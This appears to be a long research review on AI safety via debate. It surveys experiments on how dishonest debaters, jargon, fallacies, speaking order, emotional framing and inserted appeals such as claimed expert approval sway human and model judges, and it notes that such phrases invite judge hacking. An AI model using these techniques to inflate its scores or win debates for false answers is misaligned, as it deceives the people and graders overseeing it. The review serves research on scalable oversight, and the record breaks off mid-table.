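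Two further results from the same experiments suggest that an opponent doesn't neutralize every other influence on the judge. Model judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Free argument therefore helped the dishonest debater, even when an opponent could answer it. GPT-4-Turbo also favored longer arguments when it judged a tournament between debaters with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words. Khan and colleagues considered this a bias and imposed strict word limits to counter it.

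The dishonest debaters may also have been weaker than future ones will be. Models trained to be honest often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer, and the researchers chose plausible wrong answers partly to prevent this. They say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. They also expect it to fail if debaters can't offer verified evidence, because the dishonest one could make up a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

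The comparison with consultancy is also weak because, according to Michael, the model judge believed whatever the consultant argued about 90% of the time, so almost any other method would have looked good beside it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also compares debate with double consultancy, a stricter baseline that has two speakers but no replies. Debate was ahead by 3.7 percentage points on hard questions and 0.3 on easy ones, so refutation added little to the benefit of hearing two cases.

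### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people already have opinions about, whereas hardly anyone has a prior opinion about an obscure science fiction story. The judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. They assessed specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. Each judge answered, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again.

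Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was about 15 points higher for those who saw a debate than for those who saw a consultant. Among skeptics, the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The most direct evidence that an opponent protects judges comes from judges who started with the correct answer. When a consultant argued against that answer, about half of them abandoned it. Across all sessions with mainstream judges, the judge switched from the right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

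Rahman and colleagues had two models label the persuasion strategies in the debate transcripts. Conflicting evidence was the most common, appearing in about two thirds of the debates, while attempts to build rapport, encourage empathy or tell stories were rare. The debates therefore show what happens when an opponent answers one-sided evidence, but they barely test replies to an emotional appeal or a story.

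Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 507 people in five conditions. Three conditions had individual judges, and two added group deliberation. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half the judges started with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words.

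Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

The comparison is complicated because judges in the debate condition began ten points lower than those in the consultancy condition, and below the 50% they would have scored by guessing. A debate that only confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50%, which is half of the gain. The rest is less certain. In a third condition, judges read a debate and then answered a question about a related claim. Their accuracy was 58.4% (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%), so it might have been no better than chance.

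Results for model judges varied widely. The table gives the accuracy of models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Model judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No |
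| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Most of these models probably knew the facts already, which left little room for improvement. That would explain why debate failed to help them, but not why Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, lost almost 25 points. Every one of those debates included an opponent, and this judge still ended slightly below chance.

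The debaters in this experiment had no information about their judge's beliefs, so they couldn't tailor an appeal to them. Rahman and colleagues tested tailoring, using GPT-4o judges that played people with particular backgrounds and views. Accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters had these details and 77.3% when they didn't. This is mildly reassuring, although a model playing a skeptic may not respond to the same appeals as a real skeptic.

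### When the judge can check the answer

In the experiments with hidden stories, the debaters controlled everything the judge knew. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed that advantage by letting the judge see both the problem and the solution. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The judge, a weaker model, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution and there was no critic.

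The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. The judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It treated the critic's statement as testimony to summarize. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings, in which both conditions held together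 or failed together.

If they are right, the original argument has a gap, because it assumes that a judge who hears two speakers will compare their reasons. gpt-oss-20B treated the second speaker as one more source to defer to. An opponent can tell such a judge that a claim is false, but the judge may decide whom to believe without examining the claim.

On these tasks, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the score in any pairing, even though rebuttals are where a debater would normally object to the other's tone or claims of expertise. The critic's first statement, which already responded to the proposed solution, produced the whole benefit.

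### What a higher average can hide

These experiments are reasonable evidence that people judge more accurately after a debate than after hearing one side, at least when the debaters have evidence the judge lacks. They don't show that emotional and personal appeals stop working once there is an opponent.

Suppose the honest side wins 90% of debates in which neither debater makes an emotional appeal, and 60% of those in which only the dishonest debater makes one. If one debate in five is of the second kind, the honest side wins 84% overall, the figure Michael and colleagues found. An experimenter who saw only the average would conclude that debate works well, and would miss that the dishonest debater's emotional appeals had raised the judge's error rate from 10% to 40%.

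Debate can also raise the average without weakening any appeal. An opponent who quotes a decisive passage raises d, the judge's preference for the true side, and this can outweigh a sad story that still moves the judge as much as it would without an opponent. If no decisive passage exists, the story would have its full effect.

Khan and colleagues' result on persuasiveness is harder to dismiss, because they selected arguments for their effect on the judge. If emotional appeals had been the easiest way to win, this selection should have favored them. But both debaters' arguments were selected this way, so an appeal that worked equally well for either side would have canceled out, leaving the better evidence to decide the debate. The result fits that explanation, but it doesn't show what happens when only the dishonest side has a good story. Choosing the best of 32 drafts is also a much less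 powerful way to find a judge's weaknesses than long training.

None of these experimenters varied emotional or personal appeals independently of whether the claim was true. To do that, they would have to give the same appeal to the honest debater in some debates and the dishonest one in others, keep the evidence fixed, and compare the verdicts with and without a reply. Carro and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They assigned the claims, so they measured how debate performs on average, but a debater free to choose might find the claims on which debate performs worst. In the invented example, if training taught every dishonest debater to make the appeal and no honest debater learned to answer it, accuracy would fall from 84% to 60% with the same judge and evidence.

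## The case that presentation sways human judges regardless of truth

Debate works only if the judge notices when one side has refuted the other. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, worry that people might not be good enough at this. They describe debate as an amplifier. If judges have a bias but give it up once a debater points it out, honest debaters can lead them to better verdicts than they would reach alone. But if judges welcome misleading evidence for what they already believe and won't listen to objections to it, the debater who supplies the most such evidence may win.

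They suspect that debate improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and fails for judges below it. They call this an intuition and say that only experiments can show whether people are above the threshold.

Irving and Askell give the example of a hiring study in which researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés and assigned the names at random. The name changed the chance of a reply even when the résumés were otherwise identical. In a debate, an argument against a candidate that relied on the name might look so plainly racist that some judges would disregard it. But Irving and Askell expect that advanced systems might learn to put such arguments in coded language, which sounds more convincing and is harder to object to.

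They also asked whether people judge calm, factual debates better than debates meant to stir strong emotions, and acknowledged that the reverse might be true. The main experiment on presentation since then left emotion out.

### Four treatments, applied to either side

Liu and colleagues gave the same rhetorical treatment to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others. They used four short mysteries with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious. The judge had not read the story. Both debaters presented the facts of the case, then argued their side and gave a rebuttal. Neither could invent facts.

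In one of the mysteries, a wealthy hostess leaves a diamond necklace on her bed during a party. The thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels dent the bedroom carpet. The innocent suspect is Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has pockets large enough to hide the necklace.

Each mystery had one plain debate and 16 treated ones (four treatments, two sides, two versions of each), for 68 debates in all. The table shows how far each treatment shifted the verdict toward the side that used it.

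| Treatment | What the debater does | Closest appeal | Shift in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Makes one early point the yardstick and keeps returning to it | Logos | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Uses one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning, such as a straw man | Logos | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | Ethos | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
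| Verbosity | Adds another supporting reason and the facts behind it | Logos | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

These techniques match Aristotle's appeals only loosely. The fallacies are the apparent proofs he warned about, and anchoring is a way of arranging an argument. Jargon comes closest to ethos, because it makes the speaker sound like an expert through the speech itself. For example, a witness who is slightly wrong about the time is described as one who "presents a localized temporal inconsistency". Verbosity differs from the others because it gives the judge a real additional reason, and a judge who responds to that reason isn't necessarily making a mistake.

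Each of the 369 judges, recruited online, read one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for picking the side that accused the culprit. Of the judges, 66.9% chose side A when it had the treatment, and 49.7% chose it when side B did. Half of that gap, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift toward the treated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four treatments had a statistically significant effect on its own, but only 72 to 76 judges saw each one. The four estimates are too close together to show that one treatment works better than another.

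The shift seems to have depended little on which side was right. The study's published totals imply that judges chose the treated side about 60% of the time when it accused the culprit and about 57% of the time when it accused the innocent suspect. The gap should have been larger if the treatments had mainly helped judges recognize good arguments.

In the raw figures, 70.8% of judges in the plain debates chose side A, which is more than when side A had the treatment. Compared with the plain debates, the treatment raised side B's share by 21 points but did not raise side A's. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this may be chance. Still, the evidence for an advantage over plain speech comes only from the debates where side B had the treatment.

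### What the shift would do to a better judge

Judges in this experiment were right only about 52% of the time, and even in the plain debates they did little better than chance. A developer would presumably use better judges, so the question is how the same treatment would affect a judge who is normally right 75% of the time.

Liu and colleagues estimate that a treatment adds 0.366 to the log-odds of a judge choosing the side that uses it. If a judge would otherwise choose the true side 75% of the time (log-odds of about 1.10) and only the false side uses the treatment, the judge's accuracy falls to 68% (log-odds of 0.73). The ends of the study's 95% interval give an accuracy between 62% and 73%.

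The calculation assumes that the treatment moves a good judge's log-odds as much as it moved these judges', that it works equally well for true and false answers, and that the honest debater neither uses it nor responds to it. The first assumption is the most doubtful, because whatever makes someone a good judge may also make them harder to sway. If all three hold, a judge who is right 95% of the time would drop to 93%, while one who is guessing would drop to 41%.

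### An opponent who never replied

Liu and colleagues first showed every treated debate to six AI models and kept it only if the treatment moved at least one model's verdict toward the treated side and moved none away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from passages already selected for swaying AI models, and typical jargon or padding may have less effect.

They also told the debaters which strategy to use. A debater trained against human judges might never adopt those strategies, or might find much better ones. Irving and Askell raised a similar problem, that an experiment with unpracticed debaters could show honesty winning even if practiced debaters would learn to lie successfully.

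A third limit matters more for debate. To keep everything else constant, the researchers rewrote only the treated side's arguments and rebuttals. They left the opponent's words as they were in the plain debate, so no opponent objected to the jargon or named the fallacy. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can influence judgments even when the other side has the opportunity to respond, but the opponent in these debates disputed the accusation without having any opportunity to respond to the treatment.

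The result still weakens one version of the argument for debate, that hearing a competing case is enough to cancel out the effect of a speaker's style. It leaves open whether an opponent could counter the treatment by pointing it out.

### Judges who noticed, and judges who felt sure

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed biased behavior and which side it came from. They reported bias in 55% of the treated debates, but also in 49% of the plain ones. Only 30% correctly named the treated side, and 11% identified the kind of treatment. Verbosity was the easiest to recognize.

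People who correctly identified the treated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognizing the treatment may lead people to discount the argument. But the question came after the verdict, so voting against a side could also have made people more willing to call it biased.

Identifying the treated side didn't make judges more accurate. Those who identified it were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. The treated side was telling the truth in about half of the debates, so a judge who marked it down whenever its style seemed suspicious would reject true answers along with false ones.

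Judges could not rely on their own confidence. The odds of choosing the treated side rose by about 19% with each point on a seven-point confidence scale, though this result was barely significant. Judges who gave one of the top two ratings were right less than half the time. Familiarity with the particular treatment made no difference to how often judges chose the treated side.

Of the judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Much of this gap comes from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence chose correctly, against 4 of the other 16. Many of those who chose wrongly had focused on the colonel's pockets. But relying on physical evidence didn't protect judges from presentation, since judges who cited it still sided with the treated debater 69% of the time.

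### Speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% and 32%. If these figures held generally, an honest debater who spoke second would lose more often than not.

The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the mysteries and always second in the other two. The gap between 63% and 41% may therefore be at least partly because the second pair of mysteries was harder.

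Votes on the mystery website, where people read the whole story, suggest that the two stories in which the true side spoke second were, if anything, easier than the two in which it spoke first. Readers who voted on the culprits found them guilty 66% and 88% of the time in those two stories, and 82% and 58% of the time in the others. That makes a real order effect more likely, but the debaters may have argued some stories more convincingly than others, and four stories are too few to rule this out. Running each debate again with the speaking order reversed would settle the matter.

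Speaking order also has nothing to do with what the debaters say, so neither debater can answer it. A debater can object to an opponent's jargon, but pointing out that the opponent went first doesn't help the judge decide how much to adjust.

### Photographs of wounds

The four treatments in the detective debates did not include emotional framing or the halo effect, in which a good impression of a speaker in one respect influences how people judge them in others. *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, had listed emotional framing among the things that can affect a verdict and proposed studying the halo effect. The researchers who ran the detective debates also excluded stories about serious crimes to spare participants discomfort, so the judges had little to be angry or afraid about.

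Psychologists who study juries have tested how emotional material affects verdicts, usually by giving volunteers a trial summary and asking them to reach a verdict. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, gave 102 Australian students the same murder case. Some read a detailed description of the victim's wounds and others read a plain one. Some also saw photographs of the wounds, others saw neutral photographs, and the rest saw none.

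*The grim power of grim evidence* (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2007) reports conviction rates of 8.8% without photographs, 38.2% with neutral ones and 41.2% with gruesome ones. With about 34 people in each group, those rates represent 3, 13 and 14 votes to convict. Showing jurors any photographs mattered far more than showing them gruesome ones, which added only one vote. A gruesome written description changed neither the jurors' emotions nor their verdicts.

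A larger body of research on photographs shows the same pattern. *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025) reviews this research and cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Grady and colleagues. The meta-analysis found that gruesome photographs increase guilty verdicts slightly compared with neutral photographs, and by more compared with no photographs.

A photograph can affect a verdict through the information it carries as well as the emotion it provokes. Jessica Salerno separated the two by showing some mock jurors gruesome photographs in color and others the same photographs in black and white. Everyone in the first experiment also read about the injuries and saw neutral photographs, according to CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone*. The color versions led to more convictions than the black-and-white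 ones, and the jurors' disgust accounted for the difference. Color adds very little information about who committed a murder, so this is good evidence that emotion caused the extra convictions.

Van Doorn and colleagues reviewed nine experiments that tested which emotions link gruesome evidence to a guilty verdict. Six measured disgust, and three of those found that it linked the two. The reviewers gave those three more weight because they had larger or more representative samples. Fear and sadness usually played no part. Anger mattered in only two of eight experiments, including Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's, where anger at the defendant made a difference but anger at the crime did not. These results don't fit well with a general theory that bad feelings make people convict.

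Unlike the detective debates, mock trials usually have no correct verdict, so they can show that a photograph of the victim's wounds raises convictions but not whether it makes jurors worse at telling guilty defendants from innocent ones. Still, there is strong reason to doubt that the effect depends on whether the defendant is guilty, because the photograph shows how the victim died and would be the same if the defendant were innocent. The photograph also helps only the prosecution, since the defense has no equally vivid picture of innocence to offset it.

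### Feelings that change how people read the evidence

Research on civil trials suggests that emotion can also affect how people interpret the rest of the evidence. In three cases, *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* finds that mock jurors who felt more negative toward the defendant agreed more with the plaintiff's evidence and less with the defendant's, even when the evidence was unrelated to the defendant's behavior. They were then more likely to find the defendant liable, and they believed they had been impartial.

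If AI debates work the same way, an opponent who gets the judge to disregard an emotional passage would undo only part of the harm, because the passage may already have affected how the judge read the rest of the evidence. However, the finding is a correlation, and people may have come to dislike the defendant because they found the plaintiff's evidence strong. It also concerns feelings about a party to the case, and a judge's dislike of a debater might have a weaker or stronger effect.

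Emotional words have swayed judgments less consistently than pictures have. Some courts let victims or their families describe what a crime did to them. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* summarizes a review of 36 studies of such statements. They led to harsher sentences in five of seven sentencing experiments, but made the death penalty more likely in only seven of 24. The review found too little evidence to say what the statements do in general. Counting significant results this way can hide a small effect that most of the experiments were too small to detect, but it does rule out that a moving statement reliably decides the outcome.

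Most AI debates so far consist of text, but the clearest emotional effects in the courtroom research come from color photographs, and the vivid prose that Bright and Goodman-Delahunty tested had no effect. The evidence that a written emotional appeal would sway a debate judge is weaker than the evidence for jargon, length and the other features, which itself comes from a single experiment. The courtroom studies may understate the effect of written appeals, though, because the people who wrote the trial materials weren't trying to move one particular reader and couldn't learn from earlier verdicts.

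### Can a model out-present a person?

An appeal has to be well made to work, so it also matters how good AI debaters are at presentation. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate lasted six turns and followed the Oxford style, in which one side defends a motion and the other opposes it. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. They picked a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

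The model generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but only matched them on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. It won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth out of 21 by average score.

This shows that even an older model can present better than practiced speakers, but it gives little support to the idea that presentation decides debates. If the raters had simply rewarded presentation, the model should have won clearly more than half of its debates, but its record was closer to what its substance would predict. The motions had no known right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the model's presentation would have helped it defend a false claim.

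The raters' own opinions also tended to move toward the side they named as the winner, whether human or model. Some raters may have picked that side because it had already changed their minds. But if judging a debate does change what people believe, a judge who picks a false answer may go on believing it afterward.

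## How model judges respond to emotion, credibility and consensus

Developers would leave most debates to model judges, which learned from human writing and may defer to experts and crowds as people do. Researchers have tested this by inserting appeals into answers and checking whether a judge's scores or choices change. Appeals to pity did little, while claims that an expert had approved the answer, or that the judge itself had approved similar ones, often swayed the judge. Most of these effects were small, and some depended on how the researchers worded and labeled the appeals.

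### Seven appeals attached to wrong solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) based their experiment on Aristotle's three appeals. They had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks, with deliberate mistakes in calculation, logic or notation. Fourteen language models scored each solution from 0 to 5. The researchers then added a persuasive sentence without changing the mathematics and had the models score the solution again.

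They tried seven kinds of sentence. The table covers their four main judges, which were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, and two sizes of Qwen 2.5 (14 billion and 72 billion parameters). Each judge scored all six benchmarks, so there are 24 cases for each technique.

| Technique | What the added sentence does | Filed under | Cases with a higher score | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all 24 cases |
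|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Asks for a fair score in return for careful work | Pathos | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Consistency | Claims the judge has approved similar solutions before | Logos | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Identity | Claims that approval fits the judge's role as a logical model | Ethos | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | Claims that an expert has checked the solution | Ethos | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
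| Flattery | Praises the judge's insight | Pathos | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree | Logos | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Admits shortcomings and mentions effort or hardship | Pathos | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

The last column averages the published changes over all 24 cases. Hwang and colleagues averaged only the cases in which the score rose, which makes the weaker techniques look more effective than they were. Pity raised scores by an average of 0.89% in seven cases, but across all 24 it lowered them by about 1%.

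GPT-4o was the hardest of the four to sway. Only appeals to consistency and reciprocity raised the scores it gave on average, while appeals to authority lowered them by about 1% and appeals to the majority by 4.5%. The appeals worked more often on Llama 3.1 70B than on the 8B version, so larger models weren't always more resistant. The most extreme result came from the very small Llama 3.2 1B. The average score it gave on one set of 40 competition problems rose from 3.07 to 4.69 when the solutions came with a claim of expert approval. On the other five benchmarks, the same claim raised its scores by only 3% to 5%.

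### How much a higher score matters

A 3.55% rise takes a score of 3.5 to about 3.6, which isn't the same as accepting a false answer. If the pass mark were 4, a rise that size would change the verdict only for solutions already scoring just below it. The experiment had no pass mark, so it doesn't show how many wrong solutions would have passed because of the appeals.

The starting scores were a bigger problem than the appeals. Before any persuasion, the four judges gave the wrong solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5, depending on the judge and the benchmark. This was partly because the instructions asked for a single score covering clarity and completeness as well as correctness, so a neat wrong solution could earn a lot of credit.

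The researchers also never added the same sentences to correct solutions, so we can't tell from the scores whether the appeals changed the judges' ability to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones (d′) or only their threshold for calling a solution correct (their criterion).

Small rises could still matter in training, because a phrase that reliably adds a tenth of a point invites judge hacking.

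Combining two appeals raised scores more than using one. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, appeals to consistency and identity together raised average scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark, while consistency alone raised them by 1.6% to 3.4%. None of the ten most effective pairs included pity.

On the one benchmark where Hwang and colleagues warned the same judge to ignore attempts at persuasion, the warning weakened appeals to consistency and pity but not appeals to identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make it easier to sway, because it included the persuasive language in its justification.

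### Emotion

The pity results don't show that model judges ignore emotion, because every pity sentence also mentioned shortcomings in the solution, while the reciprocity sentences described it as clear or well organized. A judge that believed these descriptions would give lower scores with the pity sentences and higher scores with the reciprocity sentences, even if it didn't respond to emotion at all.

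Arguments that people wrote to persuade each other are a better test. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. They asked eight models to play the poster, and each model said whether each reply had changed its view. One of the models was GPT-5.5, the newest judge in any experiment described here.

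Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded the posters 42% of the time and the models 24% of the time. But there were only about 60 such replies, so the figure for posters could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 54%. Emotion didn't seem to make replies less persuasive to the models when it came with other appeals. Replies that combined all three appeals were the most persuasive to both groups, persuading posters 57% of the time and models 66%.

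These figures don't separate correct changes of mind from mistaken ones, so they don't show whether giving emotion less weight makes a judge better or worse.

The models' judgments also agreed only weakly with those of the people who wrote the posts. GPT-5.5 came closest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.178, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed more with each other, at 0.19 to 0.55, so replacing one model judge with another may leave some of the same weaknesses.

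Having the models play the poster may exaggerate or distort what would happen in a debate, because a debate judge isn't usually defending its own opinion. Chen and colleagues also asked the models to predict, as outside observers, whether the poster would be persuaded. All eight models were more skeptical in this role, and emotion alone was still the least effective appeal.

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which emotional writing appeared to lead a model to reject the majority's correct answer. The model read answers from five other models before giving its own. In the question, a woman and a man consoled a friend after a breakup. The woman did most of the talking and listening while the man stood by uncomfortably, and the models had to say who failed to respond compassionately.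 Three of the five correctly chose the man. The other two, which were told to write emotionally, chose the woman, and the model agreed with them.

This is weak evidence about emotion. The model gave an argument for its answer, though a poor one. It said the two peers had a more nuanced view of compassion, since a woman who dominates a conversation may keep her friend from expressing her feelings. The model, Qwen 2.5 14B, also answered only 65% of questions of this type correctly when two of the five peers argued for a wrong answer in a neutral style. Ko and colleagues compared styles across the whole set, with three wrong peers, and found that emotional writing did no additional harm on questions where the text contained the answer.

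### Credibility, and what counts as ethos

With the labels in the table above, ethos raised scores the most, by about 1.6% on average, followed by logos at 1.3% and pathos at 0.5%. But this ranking depends on how the techniques are classified. The reciprocity sentences present the writer as careful and fair-minded, which is close to what Aristotle meant by ethos. If they were counted as ethos, pathos would include only flattery and pity, and its average would fall below zero.

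The two techniques that Hwang and colleagues classify as ethos fit poorly with Aristotle's requirement that speakers show their own character. One cites an expert who has checthe solution, whom Aristotle would probably treat as a witness because the expert is not the speaker. The other uses identity sentences, which are about the judge's character rather than the speaker's.

Aristotle gives some support for classing appeals to consistency and majority as logos, even though neither concerns the mathematics. His lines of argument in the *Rhetoric* (II.23) include appeals to an earlier judgment on the same or a similar question, especially one made by most people, by the wise, or by the judges themselves. This covers authority as well as consistency and majority. But Aristotle meant judgments that had actually been made. The judges in this experiment had never approved the earlier solutions,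 and nobody had polled the public, so these appeals are at best apparent proofs.

Chen and colleagues define the categories differently. They count personal experience, professional expertise and references to authoritative sources as ethos, so a nurse describing her own ward and a student citing a medical journal get the same label. GPT-5.1 labeled the replies. When two people independently labeled a sample, their agreement was reasonable but far from complete (kappa = 0.66).

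With this broad definition, credibility worked better on models than on people. Replies that combined ethos and pathos persuaded the models 49% of the time and the posters 43% of the time. Only about a dozen replies used ethos alone, too few to draw conclusions from. Confident wording, which might seem to belong with credibility, made replies slightly more persuasive to people but had no detectable effect on the models.

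The experiment by Ko and colleagues comes closest to Aristotle, because it told some peers to present themselves as experienced and trustworthy experts. Three of the five peers argued for the wrong answer, either in this style or neutrally. On difficult academic questions, the expert style and a style that stressed logic and evidence each lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy in every subject area. Both styles had little effect on the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and sometimes made it slightly more accurate. The researchers suggest that a more capable model may be more sensitive to persuasion, although two sizes of one model are limited evidence.

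They also tested what they call perceived expertise by replacing the peers that argued for the wrong answer with stronger models, which misled the judge more often. The judge had no information about which model wrote which argument, so the simplest explanation is that the stronger models argued better for the wrong answer, which would be persuasion by logos.

### Claimed agreement and real agreement

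Telling GPT-4o that most people agreed with a solution lowered its scores on all six mathematics benchmarks. But the same model was swayed when several peers actually agreed. Ko and colleagues tested it on questions about gender from BBQ, a social bias benchmark. Half of these questions come with too little information to answer, and the correct response is to say so. GPT-4o gave that response 96% of the time when two of its five peers argued for a wrong answer, 83% when three did, and 17% when all five did.

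o4-mini, which reasons before answering, was not much more resistant to peers' wrong answers. On similar questions about race, its accuracy fell from 99% with two wrong peers to 67% with three and 28% with five. It fell less when the text contained the answer, from 99% with two wrong peers to 88% with three and 72% with five.

These drops overstate the effect of social pressure on the models. The judge had instructions to base its answer on the other models' responses and combine them into one conclusion, so it followed the majority partly because it was told to. Each additional wrong peer also replaced one that would probably have been right, so the judge saw one fewer correct argument as well as one more false one.

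A lone peer could partly make up for this by writing more. On gender questions where the text contained the answer, Qwen 2.5 14B was right 81% of the time when one peer argued for the wrong answer in a single sentence, and 72% of the time when the peer wrote three paragraphs.

A debate has one speaker on each side, so a dishonest debater can only claim that a majority agrees. That claim backfired with GPT-4o, but it raised the scores that Qwen 2 7B gave on all six benchmarks, by 3% to 7%.

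### From one answer to two

When a judge compares two answers, an appeal has to change which one the judge prefers in order to work. Hwang and colleagues tested whether appeals could do this by having Qwen 2.5 14B compare two solutions, A and B, to each of 100 problems, with ties allowed. They added the appeals only to A.

The appeal to consistency raised A's share of wins from 36% to 42%. Nearly all of the gain came from ties, which fell from 23% to 17.5%, while B's share barely changed, from 41% to 40.5%. On balance, the appeal broke ties and seldom reversed a preference. Debate judges can't declare a tie, so an appeal like this would matter most in close debates.

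In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had a model judge choose between a true and a false answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One speaker explained the true answer neutrally, while the other defended the false one with confidence and emotion. Neither could reply to the other. The same model played both speakers and the judge. They tested five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Granite, Phi and Qwen families.

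They wanted to count confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones, so they weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence:

weighted error rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts ÷ total confidence in all verdicts

Suppose a judge gets three of ten questions wrong with a confidence of 0.9 on each, and the other seven right with a confidence of 0.6. The plain error rate is 30%, but the error rate weighted by confidence is 2.7 ÷ 6.9, or 39%. For most of the models, this weighted rate was lowest when the answers were 90 to 120 words long. Most also did worse on ordinary questions than on questions designed to trick models.

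All five judges sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence, but this doesn't show that style was the reason, because only the false answer had the persuasive style. In the simple model of a judge's choice, the experiment measures only d − k, not d and k separately. A judge who already believed a misconception would choose the false answer even if the speaker put it calmly. Agarwal and Khanna could have separated the two effects by adding debates with a neutral false answer or a persuasive true one.

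### Two advocates before a legal judge

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by having every advocate argue both sides. They used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each party. Twenty model configurations acted as judges, including many smaller models and all of the advocates except GPT-4o. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates.

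The experiment measures how much the choice of advocate affects who wins. It can't measure accuracy, because these cases have no agreed right answer. If a judge decided purely on the merits, each advocate would win about half the time, because each argued for a randomly assigned party.

Every judge favored some advocates over others. With the most unequal pair, the better advocate won 67% of cases when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, 72% with GPT-5.1, 73% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 90% with DeepSeek's chat model.

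Suttle and Lillis then removed one advocate. They had each judge decide a case on the facts alone, then showed it an argument by GPT-5.1 for the party it had ruled against. In a second version, the judge also saw its own first answer, and the argument came as a reply from the user. The table compares six of the judges.

| Judge | Two advocates: average share won by the better one | One advocate: judge switches sides | One advocate, first answer shown: judge switches sides | Two advocates: result changes when the order is reversed |
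|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 11% | 55% | 18% |
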